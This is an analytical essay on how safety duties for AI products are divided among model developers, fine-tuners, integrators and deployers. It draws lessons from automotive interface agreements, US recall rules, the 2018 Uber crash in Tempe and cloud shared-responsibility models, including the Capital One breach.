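# Who Is Accountable for Safety When an AI Product Is Built by Several Companies

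## The companies between a base model and its users

An AI product usually involves several companies. One trains a large model, others adapt it and build it into software, and a bank, school or hospital offers that software to users. Researchers call this an AI or algorithmic supply chain. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) defines it as several actors, linked by flows of data, who contribute to producing, deploying and using an AI technology.

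Dividing the work makes commercial sense because few organisations have the data, computing power and expertise to train a leading model, while almost any company can rent one. But it complicates safety. Someone has to test the model, monitor it once people rely on it, and act when it fails, and in a chain of four or five companies each can assume that another is doing so. Older industries have had to resolve the same problem. Carmakers sign a development interface agreement with each supplier, and cloud companies publish a shared responsibility model that divides security work between them and their customers.

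### The roles, and a hospital as an example

A foundation model is a model trained on broad data that others adapt to many uses. Suppose company A, the model developer, trains one on a very large collection of text. Company B, the fine-tuner, trains it further on medical text, which changes its weights, the numbers inside the model that determine what it produces. Company C, the integrator, sells hospitals an electronic records system and builds B's model into it to summarise notes, adding written instructions, a connection to the patient's file and filters. Hospital D, the deployer, buys the system and gives it to its doctors.

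Often a fifth company, a cloud host, runs the model on its servers and rents out access to it. In many cases, the host did not develop the model. If A's model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download, run and change the weights, B does not need a host, and A may never learn that B exists.

The companies are invented, but the setting is ordinary. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI, according to ASTP (2025), the technology policy office of the US health department. *Are hospitals actually using AI?*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports from the same data that 80% of those hospitals used models from the vendor of their records system, as D does. These figures cover models that predict things such as a patient's risk of getting worse, not language models that write text.

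| Role | What it can change | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer (A) | Training data, weights, terms of release | Its own training and test results; traffic, if it runs the model itself | The finished products and the people they affect |
| Fine-tuner (B) | Weights, through further training | Its own data; behaviour before and after its changes | How A built the model; where the product ends up |
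| Integrator (C) | Instructions, data sources, tools, filters | Application logs; its own instructions | Training data; instructions that others add |
| Deployer (D) | Who uses the product, for what, and with what human checks | Real cases and real mistakes | Nearly everything upstream of C |
| Cloud host | Which models and versions it offers; platform filters | Volume of use, and content where contracts allow | What the outputs lead to |

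The blind spots come partly from business secrecy and partly from how the technology works. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, point out that a company can fine-tune a working model without knowing how its developer built it, and that the developer need not know who will fine-tune it or why. A system prompt is a standing text that a company places before whatever the user types. *Position is Power* (2025) describes how each organisation in a chain can add one while seeing only its own, so C may be writing instructions on top of a rule it has never read.

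Records are also divided among the companies. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in language-model applications, places evaluation reports with the model developer, fine-tuning records with the fine-tuner, and application logs with the company that builds the application. An investigator trying to work out how one bad summary was produced at hospital D might need all of these records from three companies, each with its own lawyers.

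Writers use the role names differently. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the company that adapts a model the "deployer", so hospital D would be the "user". One organisation can also hold several roles. A hospital with its own data scientists might fine-tune the model again, which would make it a developer of sorts as well as a deployer.

### Three duties, and who answers for them

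Alignment testing means checking whether a model behaves as intended, including under pressure and in unusual situations. For the summariser, a tester might ask whether it invents a diagnosis when the notes are thin, or whether a stray sentence in a pasted letter can divert it from its task. Monitoring means watching the product in use, because tests miss things and both models and users' habits change after launch. Incident response means finding the cause after a failure, limiting the harm, repairing the fault and warning others who run the same model.

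Doing one of these tasks is different from being accountable for it. C might pay a specialist laboratory to test the summariser, but C must still answer for it if the tests were poor or never took place. Cobbe and colleagues treat accountability as a relationship in which an actor gives an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a regulator, which judges the account and can impose consequences. Companies can easily share a task, but if they also share accountability for it, each can blame the others. This is the argument for naming one accountable party per duty.

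Accountability is usually shared even within a single organisation. Three-quarters of the hospitals in the ASTP data said that multiple entities were accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and Healthcare Dive reports that a quarter named four or more. Shared accountability doesn't prevent evaluation, since 82% of hospitals checked accuracy and 79% evaluated or monitored their tools after launch, although fewer did so for all or most of their models. But a risk score is comparatively easy to evaluate because the patient's later course shows whether it was right, whereas a free-text summary has no such outcome to check it against.

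An accountability gap is a safety duty that no party holds, or that a party holds without the knowledge or power to perform it. Both forms can occur at hospital D. Suppose A tested its model for dangerous answers before release, B tested its version on medical exam questions, and C checked that summaries reach the right patient's file. Nobody has tested whether the summariser drops an allergy that appears once in forty pages of notes, because no contract mentions that test. If C's contract did mention it and made D responsible for validating the summaries, D would hold the duty but be poorly placed to perform it. D can't inspect B's changes or C's instructions, may hear of a new model version only after the switch, and can't repair the faults it finds. Assigning the allergy test to a party closes the first kind of gap, but closing the second requires D's suppliers to give it information and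 rights, or someone else to take over the duty.

Brown (2023) warns in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* that companies serving customers directly may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. Reed and colleagues, drawing on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, turn this point into a test, under which accountability is coherent only when the same party has both knowledge and control at the same time. They give three reasons why an organisation like D lacks the knowledge. First, suppliers keep what they know to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. Second, a supplier may not realise that it has created a risk. Third, some risks arise only when several suppliers' technologies are combined, and they stay hidden until someone uses the product. Disclosure rules can address only the first problem, because suppliers can't disclose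 what they don't know.

Making one company answer for everything does not work either. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency that advises on telecommunications and information policy, sets out the arguments for holding developers responsible and for holding deployers responsible. Developers make the critical early decisions and have privileged knowledge of the model. Deployers choose the setting, on which the actual effects depend, and may use the product in ways that nobody upstream intended. The agency concludes that both should be accountable, and that information about intended uses should pass down the chain and information about actual effects should pass back up. That seems right, but the agency did not decide which company must do what, and left that to later work.

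### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in the chain beyond which a company cannot see. A company generally knows the firms it deals with directly, and it may know whom those firms deal with. Beyond that, it may be unable to find out who is involved or where data goes. Hospital D knows C and has perhaps heard of B, but may have no idea that the product uses A's model. Likewise, A knows B as a customer but may have no idea that its model is summarising patient notes.

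Even a company that knows exactly who its supplier is may have no access to the supplier's tests. This is most damaging for risk assessment, which requires knowing both how the model was made and what people will do with it. A knows how the model was made, and D knows something about how people will use it. Cobbe and colleagues argue that in many cases no actor has enough knowledge of both, or control over both, to assess the risks reliably. They saw a related legal problem in the draft of the EU's AI Act. A customer that used an AI service for a purpose its provider had not intended could become responsible for training and testing requirements that it had no way to meet, while the provider would no longer be responsible for them. They warned that this might encourage companies to certify what they could not know.

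The paper argues from how the services work and does not measure how far along the chain any real company can see. Its conclusion that risk management is arguably the wrong approach for such chains is also stronger than it needs to be. A hospital can learn a good deal about a summariser by comparing a few hundred summaries with the original notes, without access to the model's weights. It can't learn this way whether the result will hold after the next model update, or why a particular error occurred. The horizon also depends partly on contracts. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers could ask customers about their purposes before giving them access, as banks do, and could watch for misuse of their services, but they expect these measures to reveal only one or two steps of the chain.

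### Engineers who expect the next company to do it

Limited visibility would matter less if people at each step tried to find out more. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022; journal version 2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about the harms their systems might cause. The engineers readily acknowledged harms, but almost always said that dealing with them was the job of someone in the chain outside their own team.

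Interviewees' views of who was responsible depended on their position in the supply chain. Each had a reasonable explanation for leaving the work to someone else, and as a result it was not done. One interviewee high up the chain compared the work to making the machinery that makes pipe, which a customer then turns into gun barrels, and saw no way to prevent the harm without being the one who made the gun. Further down, an engineer who built machine translation demonstrations did not think it was his job to address bias in the output, because he expected the next engineer to know about bias and thought the final responsibility lay with the client. Near the bottom, a technical lead at a firm making virtual-reality software for defence customers was relieved that programme managers stood between him and the users.

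Widder and Nafus trace the habit to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that engineers can use without knowing what is inside them. Modularity lets large groups build large systems, but it becomes a problem when engineers decide that consequences outside their module are not part of their job. Company routines reinforce this. One participant did no responsible AI work because no time was allocated for it, and several teams passed the ethics paperwork to contractors.

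The study's 27 interviews, some of them arranged through the researchers' own contacts, can't show how common the attitude is, and they predate the boom in products built on language models. The study also contains counterexamples. One team removed parts of its software that would have made it too easy to turn a face detector into a system for identifying people. Another participant's company cancelled a contract after press reports about what the customer was doing. Companies upstream have more control than the pipe-maker's story suggests, though the company that cancelled the contract used its control only under the threat of bad publicity. Of the remedies that Widder and Nafus discuss, the most practical for companies linked by contracts is for customers to routinely ask suppliers for documentation and for contracts to require suppliers to provide it.

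### How concentrated the chain is

Until recently there was little data on who supplies whom. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used public documents to map these relationships. They started with 36 foundation model providers and searched for each one, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026, using phrases about partnerships, investments and licences. A language model then extracted relationships from more than 13,000 of the resulting news articles, press releases and company pages. Of 50 randomly chosen relationships, 45 matched their source on every field, four could no longer be checked against their source, and one had the wrong status.

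After merging duplicate names and dropping organisations that rarely appeared, the researchers had 4,520 actors. Some real companies are connected in the same way as those in the hospital example. According to the dataset, ByteDance reaches OpenAI's models through a licence for Microsoft's Azure cloud, and IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. Cobbe and colleagues think a company can see no further than about two steps along its supply chain. Counting only established supply relationships, 852 organisations lay within two steps downstream of OpenAI, 924 of Anthropic and 1,019 of Google.

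The team measured concentration among companies in several ways, including the share of all recorded relationships held by the best-connected tenth of companies and the Gini coefficient. The Gini coefficient is 0 if all companies have the same number of relationships and 1 if a single company has them all.

| Relationships between companies | Companies | Share of the top 10% | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
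| All | 3,677 | 80.0% | 0.835 |
| AI models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 0.873 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 0.881 |
| AI data | 559 | 71.1% | 0.764 |

A third measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of the companies' shares, H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ². Its inverse, 1/H, is the number of equally large companies that would produce the same H. For AI models 1/H is 27.6, so relationships among 1,204 companies are about as concentrated as if 28 equally large companies held them all.

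The method accounts for some of this. A search that begins with 36 model providers will make model providers look central, and 28 is not far from 36. The count also omits private deals and gives a pilot project the same weight as a billion-dollar contract. Cen and colleagues expect that weighting by revenue would show more concentration. They also report that concentration has risen over time, but the evidence for this is mixed. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share have gone up since the end of 2023, but so has 1/H, and a rise in 1/H alone would suggest a more even spread.

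Broadly, a few suppliers clearly have very many dependants, and this affects what companies can demand of each other. A provider depends only a little on each customer, as Cobbe and colleagues observe, while the customer may depend on the provider for the core of its product, often under a standard contract it cannot negotiate. A flaw in A's model can reach every product that relies on it. B, C and D would all benefit from seeing A's test results and from early warning of changes, but B is one customer among hundreds, and C and D have no contract with A at all.

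## How carmakers and suppliers divide safety work

Like the hospital's summariser, a driver assistance system is built by several companies. One supplier makes the camera, another the radar, and others the brakes and the engine controls. The carmaker combines them into a car that should stop for a pedestrian. But the car industry has a standard document for dividing the safety work, called a development interface agreement, in which a carmaker and a supplier write down who does which task and what evidence each will show the other.

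ISO 26262, a standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011, requires this agreement. The standard covers functional safety, which means preventing harm from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. The current edition of Part 8 is ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), and its clause 5 sets the rules for development shared by several companies. Customer and supplier must comply with the standard jointly, at each level of the chain, down to the subcontractors of subcontractors. A carmaker therefore doesn't need a contract with the firm that makes a chip inside its brakes, because the brake supplier should already have an agreement with that firm. Hospital D has no contract with model developer A either, but it has no comparable reason to think that the companies in between have reached any agreement.

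The amount of safety work depends on the risk. Engineers assign an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. Below A, the industry's normal quality control is enough.

### From choosing a supplier to assessing its work

Carmakers and suppliers begin dividing the work before they have an agreement. A carmaker has to judge whether a bidder can develop parts of comparable complexity and ASIL. ISO lists evidence the carmaker can use, including the bidder's quality management system, its record on earlier projects and the results of past safety assessments. *DIA und die Schnittstelle zwischen OEM und Lieferant* (Gerstmayr, 2014), a German safety engineer's talk on the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, adds that the carmaker's request for a quotation must formally ask for compliance with the standard and include the safety goals or requirements for the part.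 The bidder can then include the safety work in its price.

Carmakers have some choice about how much to reveal at this stage. ResilTech, an Italian engineering firm, notes in its slides that safety goals alone may not give a bidder enough information, because costs vary a great deal with the safety concept, which is the plan for how the car will detect a fault and reach a safe state. A carmaker could send the concept without the goals, but the supplier needs the goals to calculate how well its hardware guards against random faults.

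Once the carmaker has chosen a supplier, the two write the agreement. The standard has eleven requirements for its content. Applied FuSa's *Development Interface Agreement* (2025), a podcast episode for safety engineers, goes through them one by one. Each company must appoint a safety manager. The companies must then tailor the work together, deciding which of the standard's activities to keep, drop or do differently. A project that develops only software, for instance, can leave out the part on hardware. They have to do this jointly because if one company leaves something out, the other may get a document it can't use, or may not accept the reason for leaving it out.

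Next the carmaker and supplier assign the work. The standard calls the documented result of a safety activity, such as a hazard analysis or a test report, a "work product", but it doesn't prescribe which company produces which. *Integration of Development Interface Agreement, Supplier Safety Assessment and Safety Management*, by Frese (Ford), Hatebur and colleagues, explains that the standard leaves this open because it has to suit many kinds of project. ResilTech gives a more basic reason, that safety emerges from the whole system and no fixed division of work would fit every system. Even the hazard analysis can go to the supplier. According to Gerstmayr, the 2011 rules then required the supplier to submit it to the carmaker for verification.

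For every activity, the agreement must state what type of responsibility each party has. The standard's examples list "responsible" and "accountable" as separate categories, so an agreement can distinguish doing a task from answering for it. This is useful in one of ResilTech's examples, calculating how well a control unit withstands random hardware faults, because the calculation needs four companies and one of them has to answer for it. The unit's supplier is typically responsible for the calculation, but the carmaker sets the thresholds, the chip maker has to provide information about the inside of the chip, and a software company's code may detect some of the faults and so change the result.

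The parties also agree on who will carry out safety validation, the check that the safety measures reduce the risk enough. According to Applied FuSa, the carmaker generally takes full responsibility for this because it is the carmaker's vehicle, and a sensor supplier helps.

Evidence is the other half of the agreement. Frese and colleagues list what the parties have to define for the documents:

- who is responsible for it
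- whether the other party receives it or can only read it on site
- when it is due
- whether the other party gets the full text or a short version
- how closely the other party reviews it, from a spot check to formal approval

This lets companies deal with trade secrets one document at a time. A supplier that won't hand over a design can still let the carmaker's engineers read it in a meeting room. The AI companies in the hospital chain also worry about confidentiality but have no routine for settling it.

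The 2011 edition of the standard included a sample agreement, from which Gerstmayr reproduces several rows. The supplier in the sample makes a hardware component with ASIL C. In slightly simplified wording, four of the steps are:

| Step | Customer gives supplier | Supplier gives customer |
|---|---|---|
| Select the supplier | A proposed agreement for this project | The team's skills and qualifications; company rules, processes and tools; preliminary plans |
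| Settle concerns | Questions, for example about gaps in skills | Revisions that address the concerns |
| Start the project and create the safety concept | System-level plans; a definition of the system; the safety concept | Nothing yet |
| Develop the system | The technical safety concept; relevant parts of the design; the specification of how hardware and software interact | Questions; conflicts and gaps in what the customer sent; technical limits; change requests; updated models of how the component behaves and fails |

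In the last row, the supplier is expected to tell the customer what is wrong with the customer's specifications. According to ResilTech, this matters because engineers working on the hardware or software may discover hazards that the original analysis missed, or find that a planned safety mechanism doesn't work as well as the carmaker expected. The carmaker may then have to change its concept.

Finally, in the process that Frese and colleagues describe, the carmaker appoints a team to assess the supplier's work. The supplier gives the team access to information and tools, and the team recommends accepting the work, accepting it with conditions or rejecting it. Frese and colleagues advise assessors to concentrate on engineering documents instead of presentations and process descriptions. An assessor can compare each of the carmaker's safety requirements with the supplier's version to see whether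 the supplier understood it, and then spot-check the more detailed work.

The rules on who carries out the assessment appear to have loosened. Gerstmayr said that the customer did it for ASIL C and D. Applied FuSa reads a note in the current edition to mean that the customer doesn't have to do it itself, and that the supplier can use its own staff or hire an outside firm. The assessment may be less independent when the supplier organises it, but the agreement must allow an auditor chosen by the customer to visit the supplier's premises.

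There is little evidence here on how much safer these practices make cars. Frese and colleagues say their version of the process succeeded in pilot projects on chassis electronics and driver assistance, but they measure success by how much more orderly planning and paperwork became, and they give no figures on faults.

### Agreements that shrink to a table

Practitioners complain that many agreements contain much less than the standard requires. According to Applied FuSa, a development interface agreement is "surprisingly often" just a table of work products, with columns for who produces each one and how it changes hands. Such a table, with a cover page that names the safety managers, satisfies about half of the eleven requirements. It falls short on the others:

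- It lists documents but not the activities that produce them. Several companies may contribute to one document, so a single name beside it can hide who does what.
- It leaves out information that the companies need to exchange but that isn't a work product.
- It usually says who will analyse hardware faults without recording the numerical targets.
- It doesn't describe the processes, methods and tools that the companies will use to work together.

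The podcast's remedy for the first problem is to let each company refer to its existing description of how it develops products. The agreement must cite a particular version, so that a later change to the description doesn't silently alter what the parties agreed.

*The Development Interface Agreement playbook*, by the engineering consultancy LHP, describes similar weaknesses found in audits. The four most common are checks that nobody is responsible for, unstated handovers of tools and data, agreements that don't specify which system they cover, and no working way to update the agreement. The unassigned checks are accountability gaps, which the agreement is meant to prevent. Frese and colleagues also found that people had previously kept track of the dependencies between the carmaker's deadlines and the supplier's without writing them down.

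Neither the podcast nor the consultancy says how many agreements it has seen, and LHP would benefit if companies found the task difficult. Still, the complaint is plausible because a table is the easiest part to fill in and check. An AI company that copied only the table would know who must give it a test report, but perhaps not who chose the test cases or what score counted as a pass.

### Parts made before anyone knows the car

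Some suppliers develop a part before they have a customer, so they can't agree on requirements with one. A chip maker may start work years before it knows which cars will contain the chip. ISO 26262 allows it to develop the chip as a safety element out of context, which means it writes down assumptions about the future car and designs the chip based on them.

Suppose a company makes a microcontroller, a small computer on a chip, that it expects customers to use in brakes. It assumes a safety requirement and an ASIL to go with it. The requirement might be that the chip must never send a wrong braking command without signalling a fault. The company also makes assumptions about the rest of the brake system, such as that a separate circuit will check every ten milliseconds that the chip is responding and cut the power if it isn't. It designs and tests the chip based on these assumptions, then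 lists them in a safety manual, which tells buyers how they must use the part for its safety claims to hold.

The buyer has to compare the manual with its own design. If its brakes have no such circuit, the safety case for the chip fails, even though the chip works as described. The buyer can add the circuit, ask for a different chip or show that some other measure does the same job. ISO exempts off-the-shelf parts of this kind from the rules on interface agreements, but requires the assumptions to be validated in the target application. Its examples of such parts include operating systems and software libraries.

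The two arrangements can also be used together. Semiconductor Engineering's *Distributed Development Of IP And SoC In Compliance With Automotive ISO 26262* describes driver-assistance chips that combine ready-made circuit designs from several suppliers. The suppliers develop these designs out of context, but the company that combines them still has to make an agreement with each supplier.

This division is sensible because the seller doesn't have to foresee every car its product might go into, and the buyer doesn't have to reconstruct the seller's reasoning. But it depends on the seller noticing its own assumptions. Reed and colleagues point out that suppliers may not realise they have created a risk, and this applies to a chip maker as much as to an AI company.

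A foundation model is also built before anyone knows which product it will be used in, so its developer could state assumptions in the same way, for instance that a clinician will read every summary before acting on it. The assumptions would be harder to check, though. A brake supplier can measure whether a circuit responds within ten milliseconds, but hospital D would find it much harder to establish how carefully tired doctors read.

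Open-source software poses another problem because there may be no seller to make promises. Elektrobit's *The road to reliable collaboration* says that carmakers and suppliers using such software must take responsibility for the gaps and integrate, verify and validate the software together. A company that downloads an open-weight model is in much the same position.

### A parallel agreement for cybersecurity

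Protecting a car against attackers requires a separate division of work. Engineers can estimate the rate of random faults in advance, but attackers look for new weaknesses for as long as the car is in use. The 2021 standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity from first design to scrapping and has its own interface agreement. *Yours Mine and Ours AVCDL and Cybersecurity Interface Agreements*, from the self-driving car company Motional, lists what the agreement must contain. Several items are familiar, such as contacts, assigned activities, joint tailoring and work products. The agreement must also give milestones and the period for which it applies.

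*Automotive Cyber Security* (2021), from the German car industry association VDA, offers a template that uses letters to show who is responsible for each work product, who approves it, who supports the work and who is kept informed. For many documents, including the supplier's cybersecurity audit report, the supplier delivers a short version and shows the full one on site.

Under the template, the companies check each other's analysis of threats. The carmaker is responsible for analysing threats to the car and setting security goals. The supplier analyses threats to its own component, without reference to any particular car, and uses that analysis to verify the carmaker's work. A supplier that knows how people attack components like its own can therefore catch something the carmaker overlooked.

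The VDA template also covers monitoring after development. The customer and supplier each choose sources to watch for news of weaknesses, and they should agree on how much information is enough to trigger a response. Both are also responsible for analysing vulnerabilities. Sharing the work makes sense for collecting information, since the two companies see different things, but it works less well for decisions. The letter A in the template stands for "approves", not "accountable", and where both companies are responsible for judging a vulnerability, the table alone doesn't settle whose view prevails if they disagree.

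### Who must report a defect

A development interface agreement mostly covers the period before production. ISO expects customers and suppliers to agree on responsibilities for production, operation, service and scrapping too, under a separate subclause of the standard. Gerstmayr recommended including these responsibilities in the development agreement, but this doesn't always happen. The white paper in Semiconductor Engineering describes the agreement as applying during development. Once cars are on the road, supply contracts usually determine who pays for a faulty part, and recall law determines who has to tell the authorities.

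In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets out the recall rules in *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2015), Part 573 of the federal transport regulations. The rules make a vehicle's manufacturer responsible for any safety defect in the vehicle, including defects in original equipment, even if a supplier made it. Original equipment broadly means parts that were in the car when its first buyer received it. For replacement parts, the part's manufacturer is responsible.

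Responsibility for the defect is separate from the duty to report it. If a defective part is in only one carmaker's vehicles, a report from either the carmaker or the supplier counts for both. If the same part is in several carmakers' vehicles, the supplier must report on the part and every carmaker must report on its own vehicles. These provisions were unchanged as of February 2026, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes the regulations.

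Each report is due within five working days after the manufacturer or NHTSA determines that a defect is related to safety. A carmaker reporting a defect in another company's component must name that company or, if it doesn't know who made the component, whoever supplied it. A supplier must name every manufacturer that bought the defective component to install in new vehicles or equipment. The regulator can use these reports to trace a fault to its origin and then to other affected vehicles, including some whose makers haven't noticed a problem. No comparable reporting or tracing happens by default when hospital D finds that a model omits allergies.

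If a supplier refuses to report a defect, the company that bought the part may still have to. In 1983 the engine maker Cummins asked NHTSA what to do if a fan on its engines was defective and the fan's manufacturer would not report it. Berndt (1983), the agency's chief counsel, replied in *FMVSR Interpretation* that the fan was part of an engine Cummins supplied, so Cummins would have to report if the fan maker refused. A report from either company would count for both, but if neither reported, both could face penalties. The truck makers also had to report.

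The US rule therefore risks duplicate reports to avoid having none, and it gives each company a reason to check that the other has reported. Its weakness is that a manufacturer can postpone the five-day deadline by taking a long time to decide whether a defect affects safety, although NHTSA can make that determination itself.

### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 under computer control struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own experimental driving system in the car, and an operator sat in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the crash.

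Volvo had built the car with a system that warns of a collision ahead and brakes if the driver doesn't react. It was active when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's system took over. Volvo made this possible by giving Uber access to its driver assistance systems, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual report from the same investigation. Both companies told investigators that the two systems were incompatible. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals. The car's brake module also had no way to prioritize between braking commands from the two systems.

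Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded. The table sets the simulation beside what Uber's system did.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's system | Volvo's system, in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 5.2 to 2.6 | Classification changes between "other" and vehicle, then to bicycle | |
| 2.5 | Predicts that the "bicycle" will continue along the next lane | Warns the driver |
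| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | |
| 1.4 | | Starts emergency braking |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | Operator turns the steering wheel, which disengages the system | |

Every time the classification changed, Uber's software discarded the record of where the object had been, so it couldn't determine that Herzberg was crossing. The software also didn't account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had reason to expect them, because its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, operators reported meeting such pedestrians occasionally, and their training covered the situation.

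Uber had included the one-second delay to prevent violent braking after false alarms. After the delay, the system checked whether it could still avoid a collision within its braking limit of 0.71 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Police tests found that the car could average 0.92 g on that road. By then 0.71 g was not enough to avoid the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to make an impact less severe. It therefore did not brake hard, and the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

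The system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and it handled the emergency as Uber had designed it to. Another limit of ISO 26262 is that it covers hazards from malfunctions in series-production vehicles and expressly excludes how well a system performs when it is working normally. Even a perfect development interface agreement under that standard could have left Uber's most serious design faults uncovered. The same limit would matter for AI products, because a summariser that omits an allergy has usually not malfunctioned in any sense an engineer would recognise.

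In Volvo's simulation, emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle by slowing the car enough for her to get out of its way. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top of the range in which the system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian. But Thatcham Research, an independent British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Volvo's system would probably have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

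Uber relied on its operator instead. She was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands near the wheel and take over in an emergency. But she was streaming a television show on her phone, and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting. That would probably have been enough, so relying on a person could have worked. But people are very poor at monitoring automation that seldom fails, and Uber had made the job harder. About five months earlier, it had cut the crew from two operators to one. Supervisors rarely looked at the video of operators at work. The system also gave the operator no alert during the one second when it held back its braking, which was when her response mattered most.

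Uber had therefore given the duty to a person who could see the road and reach the brake, but had done little to make sure she could perform it reliably. The NTSB concluded that Uber had removed a layer of protection by deactivating Volvo's system without replacing all its capabilities. Uber's own collision avoidance was in some respects worse than Volvo's.

The NTSB doesn't assign legal fault, and its findings concern what the companies did rather than what their contract required. It gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. As contributing factors it named Uber's inadequate risk assessment, its ineffective oversight of operators and its failure to deal with their complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. At the time, Uber's self-driving group had no safety division, dedicated safety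 manager or formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. Of its six recommendations, one went to Uber, none went to Volvo, and the rest went to NHTSA, Arizona and an association of motor vehicle administrators.

Prosecutors charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reported. The criminal case was against the last person in the chain of responsibility, who had broken Uber's rule against phones but had no say in the braking limit, the one-second delay or the decision to have her work alone.

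Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, nine months after the crash, at up to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. By then it had changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's warning and braking systems could stay on. It had also worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command takes priority in which circumstances, according to the NTSB's factual report. Both incompatibilities were real, but the companies could solve them once they treated them as a joint problem.

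## How cloud providers and customers divide security

A cloud provider, which rents out computers, storage and software over the internet, publishes a single division of security duties for all its customers, called the shared responsibility model. It has far too many customers to negotiate with each one, as a carmaker can with its limited number of suppliers. Companies that rent a foundation model usually accept standard terms too, and some cloud companies have drawn up versions of the shared responsibility model for AI.

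### A line that moves with the service

The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, divides security between AWS and its customers. AWS is responsible for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware and basic software that run its services. The customer is responsible for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it puts there and how it sets things up.

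The customer's share of the security work depends on what it rents. On EC2, Amazon's service for renting whole machines, the customer must install operating system security updates, look after its own applications and configure the firewall that Amazon supplies. On S3, a storage service, Amazon runs the operating system and the platform, while the customer manages its data and decides who may read it. With finished software such as online email, the provider runs the application too.

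| Task | Rented machine | Managed storage or database | Finished software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure the buildings and hardware | Provider | Provider | Provider |
| Update the operating system | Customer | Provider | Provider |
| Secure the application | Customer | Customer, for any application it connects | Provider |
| Decide who has access | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Decide what data to store | Customer | Customer | Customer |

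Some duties are "shared," but only in the sense that the provider and the customer each do the same kind of work on their own part, and neither has to help the other. Amazon gives the example of updating software. It fixes flaws in its own infrastructure, and customers fix flaws in their operating systems and applications. The car industry's calculation of random hardware faults needs information from four companies, so it would have no obvious place in such a scheme.

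The customer also has to work out its own share. AWS advises it to read the security chapter for each service it uses, identify the laws and standards that apply to it, and review its setup against good practice. The customer can consult Amazon's compliance documents for assurance about Amazon's side. A carmaker and its supplier would settle such points together in their development interface agreement. Under the cloud model, the provider has no duty to notice when a customer misunderstands its share, so the misunderstanding can last for years.

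Because providers publish the terms, a small clinic gets the same division of duties as a bank, can read it before buying and needs no lawyers to negotiate it. The model also makes it easy to tell who must update a particular piece of software. It works less well for settings, which are the customer's responsibility even though the provider designed them, decided which options to offer and chose the defaults.

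### Capital One and the firewall that passed on requests

In 2019 an intruder copied data that Capital One, a US bank, kept on Amazon's cloud. The data covered about 106 million people. According to CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On 'Defective' AWS Cloud Services*, about 100 million were credit card customers and applicants in the United States and six million were customers in Canada.

The intruder got in through a firewall meant to protect Capital One's web applications. The bank had misconfigured the firewall, an open-source product called ModSecurity. Krebs on Security's *What We Can Learn from the Capital One Hack* (2019), citing a source with direct knowledge of the investigation, explains that the intruder could trick the firewall into relaying requests to a service inside Amazon's cloud.

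The metadata service gives programs on a rented machine temporary credentials, so that programmers don't have to store passwords in their code. Only software running on the machine can reach it. Capital One's firewall ran on such a machine, so when it relayed an outsider's request, the metadata service treated the request as coming from inside and returned credentials. Security engineers call this technique server-side request forgery. The credentials carried the permissions Capital One had given the firewall, which were broad enough to give access to the stored data.

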